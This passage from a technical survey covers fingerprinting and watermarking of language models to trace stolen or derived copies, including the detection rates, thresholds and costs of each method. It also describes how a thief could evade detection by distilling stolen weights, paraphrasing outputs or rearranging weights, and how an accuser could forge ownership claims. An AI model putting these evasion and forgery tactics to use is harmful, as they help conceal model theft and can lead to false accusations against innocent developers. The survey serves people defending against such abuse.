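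*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) takes a similar approach, planting a keyed signal in a teacher's answers to mark the students that learn from them.

### Distilling a stolen model

A thief can also combine theft with distillation. The thief runs the stolen model on private machines, generates a large amount of text, and trains a new model on it. The thief then sells access only to the new model, which contains none of the stolen weights.

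The evidence in the weights disappears because many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, turning 5 into 30. A student trained only on the model's inputs and outputs can learn to multiply by 6, but it might do so with weights of 1 and 6. A real student may also have a different size and architecture, so its weights may not correspond one to one with the teacher's.

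Some of the teacher's behaviour remains after distillation because training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answers, whatever the student's weights. The resemblance may be limited to the subjects in the training text, as it was for PROSE and for Chang and colleagues' watermark. A thief with the weights might still train a closer imitation than someone using the API, since the thief can see the full reasoning traces and the probability of every token.

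*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this route with a watermark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which makes the model favour certain tokens when particular experts are active. The researchers generated 40,000 passages of 512 tokens with the watermarked model and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. The new model learned the watermark even though it had no experts, and was only 2% to 3% less accurate than the model it learned from.

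The passages total about 20 million tokens. At the price RAND gave in 2024 for running a stolen model, generating them would cost around $100, so this is a cheap way to get rid of the stolen weights.

Students trained on text from an unwatermarked version of the model also triggered the test slightly more often than the intended 1%. The paper recommends including such students among the unrelated models when setting the threshold.

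Inspecting the suspect's servers could hurt the owner's case. An expert who compared the weights would correctly conclude that the new model descends from Llama and would find no trace of the stolen model. The new model would not count as a derivative under Shao and colleagues' definition either, because it inherited no parameters from the stolen model.

### Four explanations for a match

A suspect that behaves like the source could therefore have at least four histories. The table shows what an owner could expect to find in each case. An API watermark is one that the owner's software adds as it generates text, like the one Chang and colleagues tested. A weight watermark is part of the model itself.

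| History of the suspect | Source's weights | Similar behaviour | API watermark | Weight watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied and fine-tuned | Present | Usually | Absent | Likely, unless fine-tuning removes it |
| Distilled through the API | Absent | Likely on the subjects taught | Possible | Possible |
| Copied, then distilled into a new model | Absent | Likely on the subjects taught | Absent | Possible |
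| Trained independently on overlapping data | Absent | Sometimes | Absent, unless much of the data came from the source | Absent, with the same exception |

Comparing weights is the most reliable test available, and it separates a fine-tuned copy from the other three histories. *SELF* (2025), for example, used it to find 97.9% of related models in LeaFBench at a 1% false positive rate. But the test requires white-box access, and a negative result rules out only a fine-tuned copy.

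With black-box access, a digest such as Stemma can often distinguish a fine-tuned copy from an independently trained model, but it may not be able to distinguish a fine-tuned copy from a distilled model. Rawat and colleagues' method may not help either, since a copy of the owner's model, like a distilled model, would assign unusually high probability to the owner's answers.

Either kind of watermark can separate a distilled model from an independently trained one, as long as the student learned from enough watermarked text. Without a watermark, the relative probability of the teacher's answers is the best available evidence, but its false positive rate on independently trained models is unknown.

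The hardest models to tell apart are one distilled through the API and one distilled from stolen weights, because both learned from the same teacher's answers. Finding the API's watermark in the suspect model would suggest that it was distilled through the API, because a thief running the weights privately doesn't need to use the owner's watermarking software. Not finding a watermark would prove little, because ordinary fine-tuning can hide it.

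An owner could in principle use both a weight watermark and an API watermark. A suspect model with the weight watermark but not the API watermark would then be more likely to have learned from a stolen copy. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and the inference would fail if one watermark survived further training better than the other.

When a model's behaviour can't show whether it was distilled or copied, the owner's records can help. Distillation through an API leaves a log of queries, and Rawat and colleagues note that providers already check their queries for suspicious patterns. Chang and colleagues point out that distillers spread their queries over many accounts and resellers, so an owner may have such a log without recognising it as evidence of distillation. Distilling from stolen weights leaves no queries to find, although the original theft may have left traces in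 the owner's security logs.

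## Does the digest survive paraphrased outputs and changed deployment?

A company that sells access to a language model may add system prompts and retrieved documents, send some questions to a different model, or have a second model translate or tidy up each reply. Liu and colleagues list paraphrasing under both ordinary adaptation and adversarial change.

In LeaFBench and in the tests of Stemma, new system prompts and sampling settings harmed detection less than fine-tuning did. Paraphrasing the outputs is a different problem, because the auditor then reads text that the suspect model did not write.

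### Wording, meaning and decisions

A digest can record three things about an answer: its wording, its meaning and the decisions in it. Wording is the exact words, their order and the layout. Meaning is the content that a faithful paraphrase preserves. Decisions include which option the model picks, which facts it gets wrong and which requests it refuses. PhyloLM uses opening characters, which are wording, while LLM DNA's embeddings mostly capture meaning and Stemma relies on decisions.

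Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, give an example of what rewriting changes. They took a model's advice on coping with loneliness and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase and summarise it:

| | Original | Paraphrase | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | Coping | Dealing | Coping |
| Advice on exercise | "Exercise is known to boost mood and alleviate stress" | "Regular exercise is known to improve mood and reduce stress" | "Physical activity and mindfulness practices can improve mood and reduce stress" |
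| Layout | Numbered list | Numbered list | One paragraph |
| Suggestions | Eleven | The same eleven, in the same order | The same eleven, in the same order |

The original sentence about exercise contains seven three-word sequences, and the paraphrase contains eight. They share only "exercise is known" and "is known to", so their Jaccard similarity is 2/13, or about 0.15. A sentence embedding should place the two sentences close together, because they mean almost the same thing.

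The choice of suggestions survived even the summary. A multiple-choice answer should survive at least as well, because if the model picked option B, a faithful paraphrase must also pick B, however much the explanation changes. Other parts of a deployment can still change the model's decisions. A retrieved document may correct a mistake, and a system prompt may make the model refuse.

### Recognising models from rewritten answers

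Sun and colleagues tested how well a classifier could tell which model had written an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the rest. One group consisted of five chat models, namely GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Two others contained the instruction-tuned and pre-trained versions of four smaller open models. The table shows how often the classifier was right:

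| Text given to the classifier | Chat models | Instruction-tuned models | Pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Layout only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
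| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. The paraphrases do not fully prove this, because the one in the published example kept the numbered list and bold headings, and a classifier could identify the source of 73% of the chat models' answers from layout alone. The summaries are a better test of meaning because they removed the layout and most of the wording. The classifier was still right nearly three times as often as guessing would be.

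An owner would also face a harder task than this classifier did. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each row of the table on text altered in the same way, but the owner of a stolen model does not know which rewriter the thief uses. They could run the source model's answers through several likely rewriters and compare the suspect with each version, though the experiment does not show how well that would work.

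More importantly, the experiment, like the main DistDNA test, measured how well the method identified known models, not whether it could link a derivative to its source. A classifier of this kind could tell the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, but an owner needs a test that recognises the two as related.

Two further experiments suggest that a model's style comes largely from its latest training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained Llama and Gemma models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A digest of style could therefore miss a stolen copy that had been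 fine-tuned on another model's answers, or wrongly match unrelated models that had been fine-tuned on the same data.

Like DistDNA, the classifier named a known model even when the right one was missing. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

### LLMmap: probes for unknown system prompts

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same when an operator changes the system prompt or settings. They borrowed the idea from network security, where an analyst can identify a computer's operating system by sending it odd messages and watching how it responds. From about 50 candidates they chose eight probes that worked well together. The candidates included:

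- questions about the model itself, such as who created it or when its training data ends
- harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently
- ethical or controversial questions, such as whether climate change is real
- malformed input, such as a greeting that mixes several languages.

A model's statement about its own identity is poor evidence of ancestry. SOLAR-10.7B, from the Korean company Upstage, identified itself as GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Pasquini and colleagues attribute many such errors to training on other models' outputs. A consistent false answer can still help identify a model, so LLMmap uses it as one more feature.

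LLMmap turns the answers into a digest by embedding each question and answer and feeding the results to a small neural network. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on 42 models, each under 75 different configurations. They varied the temperature and used 60 system prompts, templates for step-by-step reasoning, and templates that insert retrieved documents. The test configurations used different prompts and templates from the training ones.

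With all 42 models in the training data, LLMmap identified the right one 95% of the time. Another version produces a list of numbers and finds the nearest stored list, so an auditor can add new models without retraining it. It was right 91% of the time for models in its training data and 81% for models added later.

The flexible version learns to give similar lists to the same model under different configurations, and different lists to different models. The 42 models include fine-tuned versions of others in the set, so the training pushes the lists of these related models apart, which works against an owner trying to detect fine-tuned copies. This may help explain why LLMmap did little better than guessing on LeaFBench's fine-tuned models. Even so, the first version of LLMmap often confused Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model it scored lowest on at about 85%, with close relatives such as its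 fine-tuned version Smaug.

### AdaptPrint: questions that suit the service

A commercial service may refuse to answer LLMmap's probes. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) checked probes against the kind of filters that companies place in front of their models. One filter rejects off-topic questions, such as a request for a medical assistant to complete a piece of code. It rejected LLMmap's probes in 133 of 144 combinations of probe and service, and ZeroPrint's in 112 of 180.

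AdaptPrint instead has another language model write questions about the service's own subject. The same filter rejected only three of its 54 questions. For each question, AdaptPrint compares the suspect with a list of candidate models in three ways:

1. It puts the same question to every candidate and compares the answers.
2. It gives each candidate the beginning of the suspect's answer, asks it to continue, and compares the result with what the suspect wrote. It does this from three starting points and keeps the two best scores.
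3. It writes a follow-up question and puts it to the suspect and the candidates, giving all of them the suspect's first answer as context.

The second and third comparisons reduce the effect of a hidden system prompt. The suspect's answer already reflects that prompt, so a candidate that is given the answer gets some of the same context. The similarity score gives equal weight to the similarity of two answers' embeddings and to the word sequences they share.

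Li and colleagues hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts, some of them more than 2,000 characters long. The first column of results compares each hidden model with 27 candidates, using reference answers collected under one general prompt. The second column uses only 12 candidates, and the three older methods could also use reference answers collected under the other system prompts.

| Method | 27 candidates, one reference prompt | 12 candidates, varied reference prompts |
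|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% |

LLMmap's 37% is far below the 95% in its own tests. The longer prompts and the single reference prompt probably both contributed. ZeroPrint's large improvement in the second column suggests that an owner should collect reference answers under many prompts, much as malware analysts should run a sample on several machines. However, having fewer candidates also made the task easier.

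AdaptPrint was sensitive to answer length because it relied on wording. It often failed to identify Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which writes much longer answers than most models, because the extra text lowers the share of word sequences that two answers have in common. A measure that ignored the extra text identified this model in 13 of 18 cases but reduced overall accuracy to 32.4%. Rewriting the answers would probably cause similar failures, since it would replace the word sequences and the candidate models would have to continue text in the rewriter's style.

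AdaptPrint tested its method on only two derivatives, both fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each at six combinations of temperature and top-p. The method ranked the original model first in eight of the 12 cases. This is encouraging, but two derivatives of one model cannot show how often the method would work on others.

### READER: evidence from ordinary conversations

An auditor who sends unusual probes may alert the operator. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using existing questions and answers, such as a customer's past conversations with a service. These conversations cover different subjects, so *READER* cannot compare two models' answers to the same question.

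READER runs each question and answer through a separate language model and records that model's internal states at the answer's tokens. The digest contains the average of these states and a measure of how they change from the beginning to the end of the answer. A classifier then estimates how likely each known model is to have written the answer.

READER combines several answers by, in effect, multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for three answers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 for model A, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for model B. The products are 0.12 and 0.03, so A is four times as likely as B, even though B was more likely on the second answer alone. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that one model wrote them all.

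The test used answers from 100 models to 500 requests, mostly about software work. From one answer, READER identified the right model 50.4% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the best alternative. From 100 answers, it was right 96.2% of the time, and it only confused models in the same family. However, every model ran at the same temperature and top-p, so the test provides little evidence of how well READER works when those settings change.

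READER did less well at detecting descent. In a test on 116 pairs of models, half of which consisted of a parent and a model derived from it, the best version classified 78.1% of the pairs correctly and found 61.7% of the related ones, slightly ahead of PhyloLM. The average state, which was the better feature for identifying models, was barely better than chance on its own. It classified 54.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for the shift between the beginning and end. A model's derivatives may therefore not share the features that best identify it.

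### ErrorTrace and KBF: what a model gets wrong

Stemma uses a source model's repeated mistakes, which a paraphrase should leave in place. *ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses mistakes to recognise model families. It maps the kinds of errors each family makes and checks where the suspect's errors fall. With the suspect absent from its training data, it assigned 23 of 27 base models (85.18%) to the right family, seven more than the comparison method. It also traced 34 fine-tuned, pruned (some weights removed) and merged models.

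Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) uses facts that a model only just knows or repeatedly gets wrong. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *KBF*) designed it for customers who want to check that a reseller is serving the advertised model. Most models know common facts, and a model asked about very obscure ones gives a different guess each time. Between these extremes are questions that one model keeps answering the same way, right or wrong, while others often answer differently.

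KBF works in three stages:

1. It asks the genuine model for lesser-known names, each with a number, such as a minor mountain and its height. It repeats each question with different prompts and settings, and keeps those that always get the same answer.
2. It asks the genuine model all these questions once more and counts how many answers have changed. From this it calculates an upper limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement with itself, at 99% confidence.
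3. It puts the questions to the suspect service and reports a difference if that limit would produce so many mismatches less than 5% of the time.

Suppose KBF keeps 300 questions and the genuine model changes its answer to six of them, or 2%. The upper limit is then about 4.8%, and the service fails the check if 22 or more of its answers differ.

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 cases in which a reseller might profit by substituting one of them for another, and raised no false alarms when the service was genuine. They then compared KBF with four other methods on five of the models, using six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents:

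| Method | False alarms in 30 tests of the genuine model | Substitutions detected out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| IRIS, which uses biases in a model's random choices | 6 | 48 |
| KBF | 0 | 60 |

KBF also detected every substitution tested when Fang and colleagues rephrased its questions as ordinary single queries, which an operator cannot easily recognise by their format. On six real resale platforms, it flagged seven of 28 services, and six of those seven advertised Claude models. The test cannot show why the flagged services differed from the genuine ones.

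These results show that knowledge of obscure facts is very stable when only the deployment changes. They do not show that it survives fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned copy might well fail KBF's check. To test whether a suspect derives from the source, an owner would have to check whether the two agree unusually often. In one experiment with four models, each repeated 84% to 93% of its own boundary answers, while the other models matched 44% to 79% of them. A derivative's agreement rate would probably fall between those of the source and unrelated models, and that gap is narrow when an unrelated model can reach 79%.

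### Retrieval, routing and short answers

A good probe should still work when retrieved documents only add irrelevant text, but if they contain the answer to the probe, the model's own knowledge hardly matters. Published tests mostly cover the easier case of irrelevant text. LLMmap, for example, inserted random passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. A service with web search could look up many of the facts that KBF asks about and answer correctly where the stolen model alone would have repeated the source's mistakes. An owner who relies on such mistakes would do better with questions that call for reasoning, because their answers are harder to look up.

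Routing means sending different questions to different models, usually to save money. It dilutes the evidence. If a share *s* of the probes reaches the stolen copy, the expected agreement with the source is:

agreement = *s* × (copy's agreement) + (1 − *s*) × (other model's agreement)

Suppose a service sends one probe in five to the copy and the rest to another model. If the copy agrees with the source on 80% of its probes and the other model agrees with the source on 30%, the service agrees on 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. An unrelated model that shared a little more of the source's training data than the other model does could produce the same figure.

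Fang and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which a reseller mixes a substitute into a genuine service. KBF sent its questions in batches of up to ten and went through the full set twice. It detected the mixture 95% of the time only when cheap substitutes handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models, or when substitutes of similar quality handled at least 22% to 55%. These figures assume that the reseller chooses a model at random for each batch. If a service routes by subject instead, an owner could score each subject separately. For example, agreement of 80% on programming and 30% on everything else would be much more informative than an overall 40%.

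Services that give short answers reveal less about the model. Cutting each answer to 64 tokens lowered READER's accuracy with 100 answers from 96.2% to 50.5%, and cutting to 32 tokens lowered it to 15.9%. READER had been trained on full answers. Sun and colleagues instead trained their classifier on text of the same length as the text they tested. It was right 93.0% of the time when they asked the instruction-tuned models for at most 100 words, and about half the time from the first token alone. An owner should therefore collect the source's answers under the same length limit as the suspect's.

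Some services return only a label or a number. A system that approves or rejects insurance claims, for instance, reveals at most one bit per question, and competent models will agree on most claims. Such a service would also reject Stemma's exam questions as off-topic. The owner would instead have to find claims that the source model repeatedly gets wrong and other models get right. None of these studies tested such a service.

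### What rewriting every answer costs

A thief could afford to have the outputs rewritten. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, according to Fang and colleagues' price list. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, could read and rewrite a million tokens for about 50 cents. A thief who charged Anthropic's price would therefore spend about 2% of the income from those tokens on rewriting them.

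The damage to the product may matter more. Customers wait longer, because the rewriter needs at least part of an answer before it can start. A small model can also introduce errors into a proof or a contract, and a single changed character may break a program. Summarising hides more than paraphrasing does, but in Sun and colleagues' example it turned a detailed list into a paragraph of about 90 words, which few customers would accept as a substitute.

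Paraphrasing the outputs protects the thief well against digests of exact wording and partly against digests of meaning. A faithful paraphrase should give little protection against a digest of decisions, because the rewriter would have to recognise and correct the source model's mistakes to hide them. A thief who already had a model capable of that would have less reason to use the stolen one. Operators who set out to defeat existing fingerprints have still succeeded in tests, but Pasquini and colleagues found that blocking or altering whole classes of answers also makes a service less useful.

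A thief who paraphrases outputs has to rewrite every answer to every customer, because any query might be a probe. The owner needs only a few hundred answers, so the costs favour the owner in this respect. In September 2026, one KBF check of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting the initial search for questions.

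## How strong must a match be before it supports an accusation?

Suppose an owner screens 1,000 services for copies of a stolen model, and five of them are derivatives. Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, the owner should expect about four true matches (5 × 0.878 = 4.4) and ten false ones (995 × 0.01 = 9.95), so any one match would have only a 31% chance of being a derivative.

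The figure is so low because of the base rate, the share of tested services that are derivatives. Unrelated services outnumber derivatives by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the matches. A match multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate:

odds after a match = odds before × (0.878 / 0.01) = odds before × 87.8

In this search, the odds go from 5:995 to 439:995, which is the same 31%. If the owner had already used security logs to narrow the search to ten services, one of which was running the stolen copy, the odds would go from 1:9 to 87.8:9, or 91%. The same score is weak evidence in a broad search but fairly strong evidence against a service that other facts already point to, so an accuser should explain why they tested that service.

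### Testing many suspects

At a 1% false positive rate, an owner who tests 1,000 unrelated services is almost certain to get at least one match. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5%, each test needs a false positive rate of 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.005%. Stemma would find fewer derivatives at that threshold, and its published evaluation is too small to show how many fewer.

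The correction for multiple testing has to count every test, including those the owner doesn't report. Someone who tries five fingerprinting methods on each of 1,000 services and reports only the best score has run 5,000 tests.

Retesting matches with fresh probes takes little effort and is worth doing, but it removes only the false matches caused by chance in the choice of probes or the sampling of answers. An unrelated model that matched because it was trained on much the same data as the source will probably match again.

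### Setting a threshold from unrelated models

To choose a threshold, an examiner needs to know how high a score can get without theft. The usual way to find out is to score a set of unrelated models, called controls, against the source. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three rules for turning such scores into a threshold:

- Use the highest score among the controls. This catches most copies, but the next unrelated model may well score higher than any of the controls did.
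- Make several copies of the source, alter them, and use the lowest score among them. This protects innocent developers, but a thief who alters the model a little more escapes.
- Take the average of the scores of both groups.

Liu and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which are small enough to train many times. For one fingerprinting method, the highest-scoring control matched the source on 28% of probes and the lowest-scoring copy on 87%, so any threshold between the two separated the groups. No threshold could separate them for dataset inference, a method that looks for signs that a suspect learned from the owner's training data, because the highest control scored 90 and the lowest copy 72.8. Liu and colleagues attribute this overlap to a problem found earlier by Szyller and colleagues, which is that the method flags independent models whose training data merely resembles the owner's.

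Language models are especially prone to this problem because most developers train on the same public web pages, and many also train on output from other companies' models. A model trained on the source's answers is not a valid control, and its developer may not know that the training data included them.

The choice of control models can decide the outcome because they are used to set the threshold for a match. If they all differ greatly from the source model, the threshold will be too low to protect a developer who happened to use similar data. Adding close look-alikes raises the threshold, so the test will miss some real derivatives, but a test used to support an accusation should include the look-alikes. The most useful controls resemble the suspect model in size, age, language and training data, since a bad test would wrongly flag models like these.

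### How many controls are enough

A test that makes no mistakes on its controls may still have a sizeable false positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *N* independent controls all pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 95% confidence, an examiner can rule out only those values of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still in play:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N* for large *N*

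The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent controls, none matching | Highest plausible false positive rate | Where such a number arises |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Other model families available to each source in the Stemma test |
| 15 | 18% | Other families in the largest test of Model Provenance Testing |
| 300 | 1% | The rate at which most papers report detection |
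| 3,000 | 0.1% | A rate that would leave about one false match in the 1,000-service search |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | The Bonferroni-corrected rate for that search |

The first two rows count model families rather than comparisons, because comparisons within a family are not independent. Li and colleagues found one false match in 2,400 comparisons with Model Provenance Testing, which suggests a rate of about 0.04%, but those comparisons came from 160 descendants of only 16 base models. Ten fine-tuned versions of one Llama model mostly repeat the same evidence, and if Llama's training data happened to resemble the source's, all ten might match. Thakur and Khoury (2026) note in *Training Leaves Traces* that the number of independent starting models limits the evidence from their own test of shared ancestry, however many pairs a researcher can form. The tests on 16 and seven families contain more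 information than those counts reflect, because each family took a turn as the source, but an owner needs to know how often unrelated models match one particular source.

A false positive rate of 0.1% for a frontier model's behavioural fingerprint is an extrapolation, however large the experiment behind it, because nobody has 3,000 independently trained language models of frontier quality to test it on. Nobody is likely to make them, since they would cost $234 billion at the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

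With a planted mark, the owner can avoid this difficulty by calculating the false-match rate. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, train a model to give set answers to ten secret questions and claim ownership if a suspect gets at least two right. They found that an unmarked model gave any particular set answer less than once in 1,000 tries. Ten questions contain 45 pairs, so if accidental matches are independent, the chance of two is about 45 × 0.001², or 0.0045%, which is just strict enough for the 1,000-service search.

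### Which model came first

Similarity is the same in both directions. If model A gives the same answers as model B on 80% of probes, then B also matches A on 80%. A thief could therefore use the match to accuse the victim, and two companies that fine-tuned the same open model might accuse each other.

Dates settle many such cases, and when they are unclear, the weights may show which model descends from the other. *Witness Overlap*, the September 2026 paper by Li and colleagues that reports the test above, mainly presents a method for doing this with a third model from the same family, called the witness. In a simplified example, each model has only two weights. The parent is at (0, 0), its child has moved to (1, 0), and the witness, another child, has moved to (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the other two models are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the child, the parent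 lies at (−1, 0) and the witness at (−1, 1), so the cosine is 0.71. These directions are similar because reaching either model from the child involves undoing the child's own training. The method calculates the cosine from each of the two disputed models and identifies the one with the lower cosine as the parent.

Real models follow the pattern closely. The cosine averaged 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child. On the same 16 families, the method correctly identified the parent 95.3% of the time with one witness. Simpler rules, such as choosing the model with smaller weights overall, were correct about 75% of the time.

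The method can swap parent and child when the child has changed much less than the witness. If the child has changed only a tenth as much, a cosine of just over 0.05 between their changes is enough. A lightly fine-tuned stolen copy could fall into this range, though averaging over several witnesses helps, and an owner can usually use several versions of its own model. The method also assumes that one of the two models is the other's parent. It was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (guessing would give 50%). Two companies' models are siblings if both started from the same open model. Li and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate tampering.

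This method needs the weights of all three models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) describes one that uses only the probabilities that models assign to text supplied by the examiner. Fine-tuning a model on medical questions makes the answers to those questions more probable, and any model fine-tuned from it inherits the change. Suppose model A was trained on law, and someone then trained it on medicine to make model B. Medical answers would be more probable in B than in A, while the probability of legal answers would differ little. If A had instead been made from B, the further training would have made medical answers less probable, which training on medicine does not do. The paper's method scores every ordered pair of models on this basis and finds the family tree with the highest total score.

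Ogawa and colleagues' method identified the right parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for guessing. They tested it on 25 small trees that they had built themselves, most with seven models. They gave it the original model, every other model in the tree, and the tasks covered by the fine-tuning. Reaching 74% also required the actual training examples. An owner facing a thief would have little of this information, and many APIs don't reveal probabilities for text that the customer supplies.

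### When the accuser is dishonest

Most fingerprinting research assumes that the suspect cheats and the accuser is honest. *FIT-Print* (2025) defines the false claim attack, in which the accuser cheats by registering a fingerprint that also matches other developers' models.

Liu and colleagues carried out such attacks on six ownership tests for image classifiers, using adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. An image that fools one classifier often fools others trained on similar pictures. An honest owner uses only images that fool the source model and its copies, but a dishonest one keeps those that fool unrelated classifiers too. The accuser can prepare these images before the victim's model exists.

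The attack's targets included Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features in photographs. It used 100 images made without knowledge of Rekognition's design or training data, and 68.4% of them produced the "stolen" result. One of the tests required only 36% to call a model stolen, even at its strictest threshold. Making the images took less than nine minutes, in addition to a few hours spent training the accuser's own models. Across all the experiments, the attack beat every test at the averaged threshold and all but one at the strictest.

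The same trick should be easy with language models. An owner who skipped Stemma's check against an unrelated model, or chose a control that rarely made the source's mistakes, could fill the list with common misconceptions and falsely identify many unrelated models as derived from the source.

Planted marks can also produce false accusations. In the scheme of Russinovich and colleagues, a cryptographic hash of the questions selects each set answer from a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure", so the owner cannot choose the answers directly. They consider forgery infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten answers is negligible, but a claim needs only two. A dishonest accuser could write ten questions to which a rival's model already gives replies on the list. Each hash would then have a 1 in 256 chance of selecting the reply the model gives, and at least two would match about once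 in every 1,500 attempts. Rewording one question changes all the hashes, so each new attempt takes almost no computation.

Registering the questions before the rival's model appears would stop this forgery. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) goes so far as to say that users can treat an unregistered claim as forged. Registration would not have stopped the attack on Rekognition, however, since the accuser can prepare those images years in advance. The countermeasures that Liu and colleagues discuss lead to a fuller procedure:

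1. When a model is finished, its owner lodges a timestamped cryptographic hash of it with a third party. The hash commits the owner to that exact model without revealing its weights.
2. The third party chooses the test and the threshold before it receives any claim, and applies the same threshold to everyone.
3. If a dispute arises, the third party generates the probes itself from the registered model.
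4. It also runs the probes on independent models of its own, and throws them out if those models appear stolen too.

SHA-256 cannot recognise an altered copy, so it is the right tool for the first step, where only the exact model should match. The third step matters most because it stops the accuser from choosing the probes. It also gives the third party access to the source model, which a frontier developer may refuse. API access would be enough for some methods, but Stemma and LLMPrint also need the model's internal scores. The third party should also limit the number of claims, because an accuser who can file many could gradually learn which independent models the third party uses.

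### Confirming a match from the weights

Weights can give much stronger evidence than behaviour. Training starts from random numbers, and two long lists of random numbers, treated as vectors, have a cosine similarity near 0. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treated all the weights of a model as one such list and compared LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with other models of the same size. Ten models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B had cosine similarities of at least 0.995 with it, while four independently trained models had at most 0.015.

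They then tried to destroy the resemblance by adding a penalty for it during fine-tuning. As the cosine similarity fell, the model's scores on standard tests dropped to the level of random guessing.

A thief can disguise the weights more cheaply by rearranging them. The hidden units inside a layer can change places without affecting the output, as long as their connections move with them. Some matrices also matter only through their product, so a thief can change both without affecting the output, just as multiplying by 1 and then 6 gives the same result as multiplying by 2 and then 3. HuRef therefore compares products in which such changes cancel. One of them combines the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token pays to the others:

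*X W*_Q *W*_K^T *X*^T

Here *X* holds the model's internal representations of a chosen set of rare tokens. If the thief multiplies *W*_Q by some matrix and changes *W*_K to compensate, the product stays the same. On this measure, the descendants of LLaMA-7B scored 0.91 to 0.9995, and the four unrelated models scored at most 0.032.

Very long further training weakens the evidence. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, tested HuRef on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs. At a 1% false positive rate, HuRef found 52 of the related pairs, but only five of the ten whose developers had continued the original pre-training, in one case on 5.5 trillion more tokens. The paper's new method first works out how a thief might have reordered the model's internal dimensions, then compares the query and key matrices with a measure that rotations do not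 affect. It found all 60 related pairs, but the 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models, so the perfect score does not tightly limit the likely rate of false matches.

Residual signatures, which Thakur and Khoury introduced in August 2026, use a different product. Each block of a modern language model adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The method multiplies the matrix at the block's exit by the one at its entrance, which cancels any reordering or rescaling of the hidden units between them. All trained models turn out to share part of this product, a multiple of the identity matrix (the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere). The method subtracts that part. For example:

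- the product is [−3, 1; 0, −1], where the semicolon separates the rows
- the average of its diagonal entries is −2
- subtracting −2 times the identity leaves [−1, 1; 0, 1].

The remainders form the signature. To compare two models, the method pairs their blocks, calculates the cosine between each pair's remainders, and averages the results. A test based only on the shared part, which the method discards, did slightly worse than guessing.

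| Suspect | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copies | Small GPT-2-style models | 0.98 |
| Pruned copies, 30–70% of weights removed | Small GPT-2-style models | 0.855 or more |
| Distilled students | Small GPT-2-style models | about 0.002 |
| Independently trained models | Small GPT-2-style models | 0.004 or less |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.995 and 0.996 |
| CodeLlama-7B, after long further training on code | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.336 |
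| Seven independently trained models | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.0004 or less |

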